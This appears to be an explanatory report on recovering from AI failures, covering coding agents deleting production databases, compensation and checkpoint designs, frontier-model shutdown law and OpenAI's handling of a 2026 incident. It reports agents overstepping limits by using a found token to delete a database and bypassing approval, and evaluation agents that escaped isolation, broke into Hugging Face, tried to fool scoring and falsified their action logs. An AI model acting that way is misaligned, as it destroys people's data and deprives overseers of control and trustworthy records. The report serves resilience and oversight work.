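In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, and the backups seemed to be lost too. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. While trying to fix something unrelated, it found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send a single delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the database.

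Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains why nothing stopped the command. The token gave access to the customer's entire account. A person who deleted data on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a command sent directly by software took effect at once. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in a post copied on Readwise that Railway kept the backups on the same storage volume as the data. The newest copy he could still use was three months old.

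Crane waited more than 30 hours without knowing whether he would get the data back. Railway's first messages suggested he would not, but the company later restored the data, apparently in full, Tom's Hardware reports. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab says the command had made the customer's backups look unavailable, whereas Crane believed it had deleted them. Either way, PocketOS could not recover the data itself or start Railway's restoration, and it had no time limit to plan around.

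Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours. That would have been more than enough for PocketOS, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. It would help less against an agent that corrupted one record in a hundred, because the customer might not notice for weeks.

A similar accident had happened two months earlier to the engineer Alexey Grigorev, who was using the coding agent Claude Code to update a website (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). In his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev writes that the agent wiped the systems behind his online courses, along with two and a half years of students' work and the automatic snapshots. He paid for a better support plan, and Amazon's staff helped him restore the database in about 24 hours.

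In both cases, the agent could reach the backups as easily as the data. A company could keep one copy of its data under an account that the agent cannot log in to, much as a chemical plant keeps its shutdown system separate from the ordinary controls.

Some recoveries have been incomplete. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a personal website whose database an agent reset in July 2026. The agent was using a tool that needs a scratch database it can empty, but gave it the live one, and all 22 tables were reset. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources, but still had to rebuild and refill parts of the site.

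The worst reported loss is also the least certain, because its source is a blog post, The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, that draws on the user's own report. The loss was at the Mythic Society in Bengaluru, India, which photographs ancient inscriptions. In July 2026 an agent wrote a clean-up command with the wrong kind of quotation marks, which turned it into a command to delete everything on the computer. The agent detected the problem and tried to stop the deletion, but a safety filter blocked the agent twice. The project's director shut the system down by hand after about four minutes. By then the solid-state drives had erased the data, so recovery software found the file names but no contents. The society lost about 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites.

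### One mistake and three kinds of action

The incidents so far involve deleted data, which a good backup can restore. Agents with access to payments and e-mail can take actions that restoring a backup would not undo.

In a hypothetical case, an agent that handles a building company's supplier accounts confuses two suppliers with similar names. It changes the delivery terms in the wrong supplier's record, sends that supplier £12,000 to settle the other's invoice, and e-mails it a confidential file of the prices the company pays its other suppliers. Staff notice the mistake five hours later.

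The database still holds the record's old terms, so an employee can restore them in seconds. Changing the record was therefore reversible, and rollback is enough to undo it.

The payment takes longer to undo because the money is in someone else's account. The supplier agrees to a refund, which arrives four days later. This compensates for the payment but doesn't erase it, because the bank statement still shows both transactions and the company went without £12,000 for those four days. Compensation was possible only because the supplier was honest and still had the money.

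The e-mail is irreversible because the company can't make the supplier forget its prices. The company can still ask the supplier to delete the file, and it can renegotiate some of the prices.

Restoring too much would make matters worse. If the staff restored the whole accounts database to that morning's version, they would lose five hours of their colleagues' work along with the entry for the payment. The database would then show the invoice as unpaid, and the agent might send another £12,000 to the wrong supplier.

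Timing and design also affect which actions a company can reverse. Staff can cancel a payment scheduled for the evening, and they can stop an e-mail if the mail server holds outgoing messages for ten minutes. Railway's 48-hour delay does the same for deletions. Reversible actions can also become harder to undo over time, as when a lorry sets out under the new delivery terms before anyone has restored the old ones.

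### Checkpoints, transactions and sagas

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's working state, such as its files and its record of progress, from which it can resume after a failure. Restoring one can undo too much or too little. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026), a study of recovery in agent software, describes a user of the coding agent Aider who ran its undo command on a bad edit and lost some of their own work as well. It also describes a user of another agent, Kilo Code, who found that its revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

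A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. Without a transaction, a crash while a bank is moving money between two of its accounts could take the money from one without adding it to the other. The database treats the changes as provisional until they are all complete. This works well inside one database, but not for the building company's e-mail, because the supplier's inbox can't hold a message provisionally while the agent finishes its other tasks.

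Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for database jobs that take too long to run as one transaction. A saga is a chain of steps T₁, T₂, … , Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately and has a compensating step C₁, C₂, … , Cₙ. If step T*ₖ* fails, the system runs the compensating steps for everything it has already done, starting with the latest:

C*ₖ*₋₁, … , C₂, C₁.

For the building company, T₁ changes the delivery terms and C₁ restores them, while T₂ makes the payment and C₂ requests a refund. If the payment fails, the system runs C₁. If the payment succeeds but the e-mail fails to send, the system runs C₂ and then C₁. A sent e-mail has no real compensating step, so the agent should send it last, when no later step can fail. If the agent sent the e-mail first and each of five later steps failed 2% of the time, 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%, of runs would fail after the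 file had been sent.

Compensating steps can fail as well. If each step works 98% of the time, all ten steps in a chain will work only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). The system has to be able to retry a step safely, without claiming two refunds for one payment. If retrying doesn't help, it needs to give a person a list of what still has to be undone.

None of this would have helped the building company. The agent updated a record, made a payment and sent an e-mail, all for the wrong supplier, but no step produced an error, so nothing would have triggered the compensation. Similarly, the car that fails to detect a cyclist never starts its fallback. An irreversible step needs to be checked for such mistakes before it happens, for example by a person who looks at the recipient and opens the attachment.

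Approval works only if people have time for it. If an agent requests approval for 200 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, the checks fill almost seven hours. An employee will probably start approving requests without reading them. If only ten of the actions are irreversible and the rest can go ahead without approval, the checks take 20 minutes. Broad permissions are risky for the same reason. One user in Hapuarachchi's study clicked "allow always" to get past a stuck installation, and the agent went on to delete files in their home folders.

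Many companies rely on human approval of agents' actions. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports on a theCUBE Research study of 25 technology and security leaders. Of the 19 whose organisations had agents in live use, none let them take high-risk actions without human involvement, but only four of the 25 had tested their response to an incident.

### What happened in 50 systems

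Hapuarachchi looked for public evidence of recovery in 50 systems, up to 9 November 2026. Twenty-six were harnesses, the software that runs a coding agent by passing instructions to a model and carrying out the commands it returns. Twelve were open-source runtimes, which keep agents running for long periods, and 12 were research systems. Hapuarachchi graded each system on eight recovery mechanisms. The lowest grade meant that the search found nothing, and the highest meant that an identifiable user had reported using the mechanism in a real run. When a mechanism had been used in a real run, the study also recorded whether the run recovered.

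| Mechanism | What it does | Reports of real use |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and resume | Restarts work from a saved state | 27 |
| Trace log | Records what the agent did | 25 |
| Human approval or interruption | Lets a person refuse or stop an action | 22 |
| Retry or timeout | Repeats or abandons a stuck step | 20 |
| Rollback or undo | Restores an earlier version of the agent's work | 15 |
| Sandbox | Confines the agent to an isolated area | 12 |
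| Validation gate | Checks work before accepting it | 7 |
| Compensation | Offsets effects on outside systems | 0 |

The study counts at most one report for each mechanism in each system, so the 27 reports about checkpoints come from 27 systems. All 128 reports come from the harnesses and runtimes, and 36 of those 38 systems have at least one. The run recovered fully in 19 reports and partly in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the outcome of the other ten is unclear.

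The mechanisms that restore an earlier state performed worst. Checkpoints produced one full recovery in 27 reports, with 13 partial recoveries and 13 failures. Some users could resume only after deleting leftover lock files by hand, and others resumed without their settings. Rollback produced one full recovery in 15 reports. Human approval or interruption worked in seven of 22 reports and failed in nine. It stopped some runaway agents, but other agents bypassed approval, and some users approved destructive actions.

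Trace logs did best, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures. A log can't restore anything by itself, but a person can use it to find out what the agent did and repair the damage. Retries, sandboxes and validation gates together account for the remaining three full recoveries, out of 39 reports.

None of the harnesses or runtimes offered compensation for an agent's effects on outside systems. Langflow and Letta came closest, since they clean up their own records if a later step fails. The products use approval and sandboxes to try to prevent harmful actions, and they restore local files afterwards. If the building company used one of them, its staff would have to notice the wrong payment and request the refund themselves.

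These counts don't show how often recovery fails. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is in GitHub issues, the public pages where people report problems with software. People rarely open an issue when a rollback succeeds. Suppose users perform 10,000 rollbacks and 95% succeed. If users report one in ten failures and one in 1,000 successes, they will file 50 reports of failure and about ten of success. More than 80% of the reports would describe a failure, although only 5% of the rollbacks failed.

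The same bias may affect the comparison between mechanisms. Users have a reason to report a checkpoint that doesn't load, since that is a bug, and the same report may also mention favourably a log that helped them repair the damage. Checkpoints therefore probably compare better with logs than they do in the figures.

The grading also has limits. Two AI models graded the evidence separately and agreed on 298 of 400 combinations of system and mechanism, and AI agents settled the disagreements. Hapuarachchi then checked every final grade against the evidence, but no second person did. The finding on compensation is more reliable than the outcome counts because it concerns what the products offer, not how often people complain. However, the search could have missed undocumented features.

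### What research systems can do

Researchers have built the compensation that the commercial products lack. SagaLLM and Robust Agent Compensation bring sagas to AI agents, and Atomix treats an agent's use of tools as a transaction. Hapuarachchi, who co-wrote Robust Agent Compensation, found that six of the 12 research systems have measured results for rollback and three have them for compensation. Of the 56 recovery guarantees stated for the 12 systems, 12 have a formal definition or proof. The study found no public report of any of these guarantees being used in a real run.

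In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) examined the more basic problem of how an agent should choose the checkpoint to resume from. In one experiment, they had a model rewrite an approved document without a required element, such as a heading or a citation. A checker rejected the new version, but the system still saved it. A formatting tool then wrote to the file and appeared to time out, so the system had to recover.

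Zhang and Liu compared two recovery rules on 20 such pairs of documents. The rule that restored the latest checkpoint selected the rejected version every time, while the rule that restored the latest approved checkpoint always selected the right one. In all 40 runs, the system restored the selected file exactly, a model repaired the document, and the final version passed the check, so an evaluator who looked only at the finished documents would have scored the two rules equally.

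The perfect scores are less impressive than they seem because Zhang and Liu built the cases so that the latest version was always the wrong one, and gave the better rule each version's approval status. The experiment doesn't show how often agents resume from bad checkpoints in practice, or whether an agent could identify a bad one by itself. It does show that a recovery test can miss that an agent resumed from a bad checkpoint if the test checks only that the restored file is accurate and the task gets finished. A model repaired the document afterwards in this experiment, but the repair would have come too late if the agent had already sent the rejected version to a customer.

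Another of their experiments shows why designers want checkpoints. When a task failed at step 2, 4 or 8, starting again took 2, 4 or 8 extra actions, respectively, while resuming from a checkpoint just before the failure always took one. If the pattern holds for longer tasks, recovering from a failure at step 200 without a checkpoint would take 200 extra actions. Restarting also risks repeating any payments the agent has already made.

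### When a restored system is still unsafe

An approval saved in a checkpoint may no longer apply. Suppose a manager approves payments to a supplier on Monday and withdraws the approval on Tuesday after discovering a fraud. On Wednesday the agent crashes, and the staff restore Monday's checkpoint, which still contains the approval. The agent can then pay the fraudster. Restoring a checkpoint can also reactivate passwords that were cancelled after it was saved and remove security fixes installed since then. A company can reduce this risk by storing approvals and permissions outside any checkpoint and checking them again before the agent continues.

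Zhang and Liu tested such a check with six sets of three cases. In each set, the system was supposed to continue in one case, where conditions had not changed, and stop in the other two. In one of those two, the evidence for every saved version had expired. In the other, a saved version was still good, but the agent had started an outside action and nobody knew whether it had gone through, so retrying could have repeated it. The system made the right decision in all 36 runs, continuing in 12 and stopping in 24. Here too, the researchers supplied the facts and the rules. A real company would have to find out whether, for example, a payment had gone through, perhaps while the bank's system was down.

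Other agents may also have acted on the bad information before anyone corrected it. A saga's steps take effect immediately, so other programs can read the results before any compensation runs. In the building company, a second agent that books deliveries might read the wrong terms a few minutes after the change and send three lorries to the wrong site, which restoring the record would not undo. If 20 programs an hour read the record, staff would have 100 readings to trace after five hours. They would need good logs to do so, but 11 of the 25 leaders in theCUBE Research's study admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what agents had done across systems.

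Some agents can change their own instructions, memory or tools. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes testing each change on fresh examples and then trying it on a limited scale before making it permanent. The limited trial matters because, as Lonkar notes, restoring the old configuration can't undo irreversible actions outside the system. If an agent sends 1,000 e-mails a day and a faulty change is tried on 5% of them, a fault that goes unnoticed for a day affects at most 50 e-mails rather than 1,000.

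Finally, the agent's own account of the damage may be wrong. The Replit agent's report was too pessimistic, and Lemkin lost nothing by ignoring it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* treats the case as a question of what happens after an AI makes a mistake. At that stage, an overly optimistic report would be more dangerous. If an agent wrongly reported that it had restored the data, the staff might stop trying to recover it, and the last good backup could expire. Agents sometimes report accurately, as the one in Antipov's article did when it told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. But a user can't tell from the message alone whether the report is accurate.

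Software records can mislead in a similar way. In one of Zhang and Liu's tests, a tampered program gave itself permission for actions that its operator had not allowed. When the checker took its copy of the rules from that program, it found no mismatch and passed the run. When it used a copy saved before the program started, it found the mismatch, but it rejected the run only after the forbidden action had taken place and did not undo that action.

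The building company's staff should therefore check each system themselves, whatever the agent reports. They can look up the delivery terms in the database and find the refund on the bank statement. The mail server's log will show who else received the price file, and the staff should assume that every recipient has read it.

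## Shutting down and withdrawing frontier models

When an AI agent deletes a database, the customer can restore a backup and keep using the same model, but if a model is dangerous, its developer may have to withdraw it from everyone. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to do this before training the largest frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time). The governor vetoed it, and the laws that followed require less.

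### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions. Before training began, the developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative under the developer's control, including exact copies and versions combined with other software.

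The developer also had to write a safety protocol that described when it would order a shutdown, and from 2026 it would have needed a yearly outside audit. Companies that rented out large computing clusters likewise had to be able to shut down the machines promptly if a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model.

Approval rules for cars and insulin pumps apply before sale, whereas SB 1047 would have applied before training. The earlier timing makes sense for AI because a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it.

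The bill was, however, a weak test of recovery. It set no time limit for "promptly" and did not require a trial shutdown, although an auditor could have asked for one. A developer ordering a shutdown had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But if a water company used the model through a reseller, the developer might not know that the company was using it. The bill also did not require the water company to prepare a fallback.

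Publishers of open models had a different objection. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, opposed the bill. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes a letter from a Meta vice president arguing that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". A developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so a duty to shut down every copy would in effect ban publication.

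The final text avoided this by limiting the shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer". A company that had published its weights could comply by turning off its own servers, even if thousands of copies kept running elsewhere. The duty therefore did not cover the copies that are hardest to stop. However, a separate duty to take reasonable care against critical harm did cover derivatives outside the developer's control, so a developer could have been sued over what a stranger did with its model.

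In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power. He said this could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment or for critical decisions. He did not mention open weights or the shutdown duty.

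The second complaint is a fair criticism of SB 1047, but it supports a recovery rule based on the function the AI serves. A hospital required to show it could work without its AI would face the same test whether the model cost $1 million or $100 million to train.

### What the later laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and explain how they respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, so a developer's commitment there to shut a model down within an hour would be legally binding, but the law does not require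 developers to make such a commitment.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from January 2027, takes a similar approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state requires a developer to demonstrate a shutdown before release.

The EU code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to a deployment gate. Developers that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks become unacceptable, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. But since August 2026, the EU AI Act has let the European Commission ask any provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine providers that do not comply.

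The European rules provide for withdrawing a model but do not require its developer to show in advance how quickly it could do so, or whether customers could cope without the model. A recall would also not reach copies of published weights that people had already made.

### What a developer can take back

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud supplier controls, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can block one customer, remove a feature, restore an earlier version or stop the model altogether. But it can't take back an answer that a user has already read, or repair another company's systems after an agent has damaged them.

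OpenAI used this control in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The updated version flattered users and could also validate their doubts, fuel their anger or encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and a longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The earlier version was back in use on Tuesday, four days after the update reached everyone.

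The rollback worked because OpenAI controlled the servers and still had a good earlier version. It also used a quick partial fix before the slower complete one, much as an insulin pump should switch to its preset dose before anyone replaces the software. Detection took longer than the rollback. Some expert testers had felt before release that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI's standard evaluations and small-scale user trials looked good, and none of its deployment tests checked specifically for sycophancy. A rollback drill would have missed this weakness in detection, since the company would have started it knowing the update was bad.

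The rollback also did not undo the harm done during the four-day delay. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and anyone who had acted on bad advice over that weekend still had to deal with the consequences.

If OpenAI had published the model's weights, it could have offered a corrected version, but each person running the model would have had to choose to install it. Anyone who wanted the faulty behaviour could have kept using the old version indefinitely. The same problem arises when weights are stolen.

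### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI had to stop an unreleased model. The company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises measuring how well AI can find and exploit security flaws. The agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, communicated through an internal software service, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

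METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that could not be solved as intended and were looking for ways to fool the scoring system. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the dates below come mainly from the company's technical report.

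| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the internal service |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator control of the service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
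| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert starts OpenAI's investigation |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another copy from the same model family |

How long OpenAI took to detect the problem depends on which signal one counts. More than eight days passed between the first theft of secrets at Hugging Face and the alert that started the investigation. But OpenAI says an internal team had already noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to the evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

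The first attempt at recovery also failed. On 5 July, staff took the compromised service offline, and by early the next morning they were running a rebuilt version that blocked one known weakness. About 47 hours after the rebuild, agents got back on the internet through a different weakness. OpenAI had restored the service without understanding the wider problem. The leaders responsible for the response did not know that the communication between agents was significant, although another team had already seen some of it.

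Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

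Hugging Face responded faster, though it could not stop the agents at their source. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week. The agents had entered early on the previous Saturday, so detection probably took about two days. Hugging Face later improved its alerts so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have slowed its response.

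The end of the attack is not good evidence of containment either. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. If an evaluation stops at a time limit, for example, the same agents may resume the attack in the next run.

### How long the shutdown took

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the evaluation. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool. They also gained control of an underlying machine. A shutdown system that relied on those same credentials might have failed when responders needed it.

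The shutdown involved more than stopping the evaluation. OpenAI reported that all workloads using the family of research models had stopped by 23 July. It halted all training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more copy in the family, which had little traffic. A drill that stopped only the busiest servers would have missed this copy. Although OpenAI controlled all these models, it took ten days from the alert to find and stop the last reported copy. SB 1047 would have required a company to perform a full shutdown "promptly".

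During restoration, OpenAI rebuilt the compromised computing cluster, removed the internal service from its research environment, and delayed some training runs. Hugging Face closed the security flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, and began replacing passwords and other secrets more widely. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of a news story, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Staff had trouble telling malicious code from harmless test code that the agents had left behind, so they rebuilt any system they were unsure about.

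By 16 July Hugging Face had rebuilt the compromised machines, but it was still assessing whether customer data had been affected. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and a company can't make stolen code unreadable the way it can make a stolen password useless by replacing it. One agent also copied some private test data into a public dataset, where anyone could have downloaded it before it was removed.

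OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to its monitors' most severe alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, before this change, the evaluation continued because staff did not think a stop was necessary. If the new rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, staff would have had to pause the evaluation by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

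The company is also building tools to stop evaluations across its systems, including automatically when nobody answers an alert. It says its current monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar one.

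Agents may also interfere with the records that monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found that agents successfully falsified their actions, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. A useful drill would therefore keep a separate record outside the agents' reach. Staff could start a harmless copy of a model on a little-used server, falsify part of its log, and measure how long responders take to find and stop the copy.

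### Accepting a shutdown and ordering one

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal describes in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training but intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

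This could prevent some failures, since the July agents kept searching for ways around the rules when their tasks were impossible. But someone still has to order a shutdown, even if the model would accept it. Developers can train a model to comply and test whether it does. They can also keep a stop mechanism that works without the model's cooperation, because the same training defect could cause both the dangerous behaviour and the refusal to stop.

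Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. An authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task, he said, according to an October report in The Next Web. After such a stop, staff would still have to deal with the model's unfinished work and keep any essential service running.

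Several bills in Congress seek stronger control over AI systems. McEachran describes the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in late July, which aims to make developers throttle, suspend or shut down systems that could cause catastrophic damage. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and guidance for controlling agents. On 24 September, Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced the AI Emergency Button Act, which he presented as a way to keep humans in control.

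A legal duty to stop would help if a developer is reluctant to lose revenue or interrupt research. In July, though, OpenAI already had the power to end its own evaluation. The delay in stopping came from missing information, a decision to continue and the difficulty of finding every copy. A kill-switch law would address these problems only if it also required alerts that reach the right people, a threshold for stopping and a timed test of the whole shutdown.

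### Harm that nobody can reverse

Recovery from the worst harms may be impossible. If someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, they could get the instructions within minutes and might not attack until months later. Withdrawing the model would prevent further requests, but the attacker would already have the instructions. Public-health agencies might limit the outbreak but could not undo the deaths it had caused.

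A model that escaped its developer's control could be equally hard to withdraw. If it copied its weights to outside computers, that copy could keep running even after the developer shut down all its own servers. SB 1047's shutdown requirement would not have covered that copy either.

In these cases *q*, the probability that recovery fails in the earlier formula *f* × *q*, is close to 1. Nearly every failure then leads to irreversible harm, so the only effective way to reduce the risk is to make failures rarer. Instead of relying on a well-tested rollback, developers would have to rely on safer training, limits on dangerous capabilities, stronger security and, in some cases, not building or releasing the model.

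The best reply is that a developer can often intervene before the irreversible step. Agents reached the internet 46 days before they first obtained secrets from Hugging Face. If OpenAI had contained them in May or June, it could have prevented the July attack. Recovering from a small failure can therefore prevent a larger one, if the developer detects the small failure and finishes responding in time. Early intervention works less well against requests for weapon instructions, because a single conversation may give an attacker all the help they need and look like legitimate research.

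A recovery requirement could also identify systems that developers should not release. A developer that had to show how it would withdraw a model after discovering a mass-casualty risk could present a tested shutdown for a hosted model, but not for one with published weights. A regulator could then require much stronger evidence that the open model lacked the dangerous capability, or refuse to allow publication.

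Applying that rule to every open model would make some recoveries harder. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it first tried commercial hosted models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face says AI analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events took hours instead of the usual days. The model's developer could not have withdrawn that copy during the investigation, which in this case helped the defenders.

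A narrower rule would apply only to models that could plausibly help cause mass casualties. Before a developer published such a model's weights, testers would need to try removing its safeguards and training it further on dangerous tasks, because people who download the weights can do both. If the modified model provided serious help with a biological weapon, a promise to withdraw the original would offer no protection. If it did not, the developer would have evidence in favor of publishing the weights, although better training methods could still make them more dangerous a year later.

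## What a recovery requirement would have to contain

A requirement to demonstrate recovery would have to deal with both a steam valve that a spring can close within seconds and model weights that no developer can recall once others have downloaded them. Existing rules and practices differ widely in what they count as recovery, how long they allow for it and what evidence they require.

| Case | What must recover | End state | Who or what acts | Time allowed | Evidence demanded | Does missing evidence block deployment? |
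|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant under IEC 61511 | The process | Safe state, usually a stop | A separate shutdown system or an operator | Less than the hazard takes to develop | Tests on site before start-up, then at set intervals | Yes, as good practice |
| Motorway lane keeping under UN Regulation 157 | The trip | Car stopped where the risk is lowest | The driver, or the car if the driver does not respond | Ten seconds for the driver, then the stop | Track and road tests by an outside body | Yes |
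| Robotaxis in California | The trip and the street around the car | Car parked or out of the way | The car, remote staff and retrieval crews | 30 seconds to answer officials, two minutes to clear an area | Test mileage and a safety case | Yes, through the state permit |
| Insulin-dosing software in the US | Insulin delivery | A preset dose | The pump, then the user | The company decides | Results of lost-communication tests | Yes |
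| High-risk systems under the EU AI Act | The AI system | A halt in a safe state | A human overseer | None stated | The provider's own tests | Yes, once the duties apply, but often without an outside check |
| Essential services, such as banks under DORA | The service | Running again, or moved to another supplier | The firm's staff | The firm decides | Yearly recovery tests | No |
| Software agents | Data, payments and messages | Restored or offset | The customer or its suppliers | None | None | No |
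| Frontier models | Control of the model | Restricted or withdrawn | The developer | None | A published safety framework | No |

Missing evidence of recoverability tends to block deployment when a company's own equipment can reach the required end state. An inspector can watch a car brake or a pump return to a preset dose. But a refund depends on whoever received the money, and a bank's move to another supplier depends on that supplier. Time limits also matter, because without one a company can call any recovery a success, however long it takes.

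American law already imposes a similar condition on chemical plants. The federal rule that Chemical Processing quotes requires an employer to carry out a safety review before highly hazardous chemicals enter a new or significantly modified process. The review must confirm that the equipment matches its design and that emergency procedures are in place. Installing an AI controller could trigger the review if the change were large enough to alter the plant's safety information. But confirming that procedures are in place does not show that the crew can carry them out.

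### The parts of a requirement

At a hypothetical water company, an AI sets the chlorine dose at 12 treatment works. Too little chlorine lets bacteria survive, and far too much can make people ill. A usable recovery requirement would make the company specify nine details.

| Part | What the water company might state |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Chlorine outside its limits for five minutes, on an analyser that the AI does not use |
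| Authority | The operator on shift, without calling a manager or the supplier |
| Time limit | 30 minutes to reach a fixed dose |
| End state | Safe water at 70% of normal flow or more |
| Capacity | Enough technicians for all 12 works at once |
| Independence | Separate analyser, dosing controls, passwords and power |
| Retesting | Every year, and after a change to the AI, the works or the procedure |
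| Conditions for return | Cause found, then a week in which the AI only gives advice |
| Actions that nobody can undo | Sending water to customers |

The trigger for recovery has to cover wrong output as well as lost output. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, gives the example of a lender whose AI keeps scoring applications on time but becomes less accurate for a new group of customers. An error limit could catch this, though errors are harder to monitor when an outside supplier runs the model and can change it without notice.

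For the end state, PCAST, a council of science advisers to the US president, proposed "minimum viable delivery objectives" for essential services. Testers can check recovery against an objective such as 70% of normal flow. British financial firms must already set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby wants firms to apply these limits to accuracy too.

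Whether recovery meets the time limit can depend on how many staff are available. Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". If the water company has four technicians and each takes 30 minutes to set one works by hand, they need 90 minutes to set all 12. If each works has an hour of treated water in storage, four will run out before they are set. Six technicians would finish within the hour. The company could pass a drill at each works in turn without noticing the shortage of technicians.

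Recovery also needs a stopping rule. Zhang and Liu point out that recovery can repeat or stall, so their design for AI agents limits the number of attempts. At the water company, an operator who has restarted the dosing pump twice without success might have to shut down the works rather than try a third time.

The company should use the list of irreversible actions to revise the design. It can't call back water that has left the works, so it could put the analyser before the storage tank instead of after it. The staff would then have up to an hour to act before bad water reached anyone.

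### How many trials count as a demonstration

Suppose recovery fails with probability *q* each time someone needs it. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

To rule out a failure rate of *q* or worse with 95% confidence, a company needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*).

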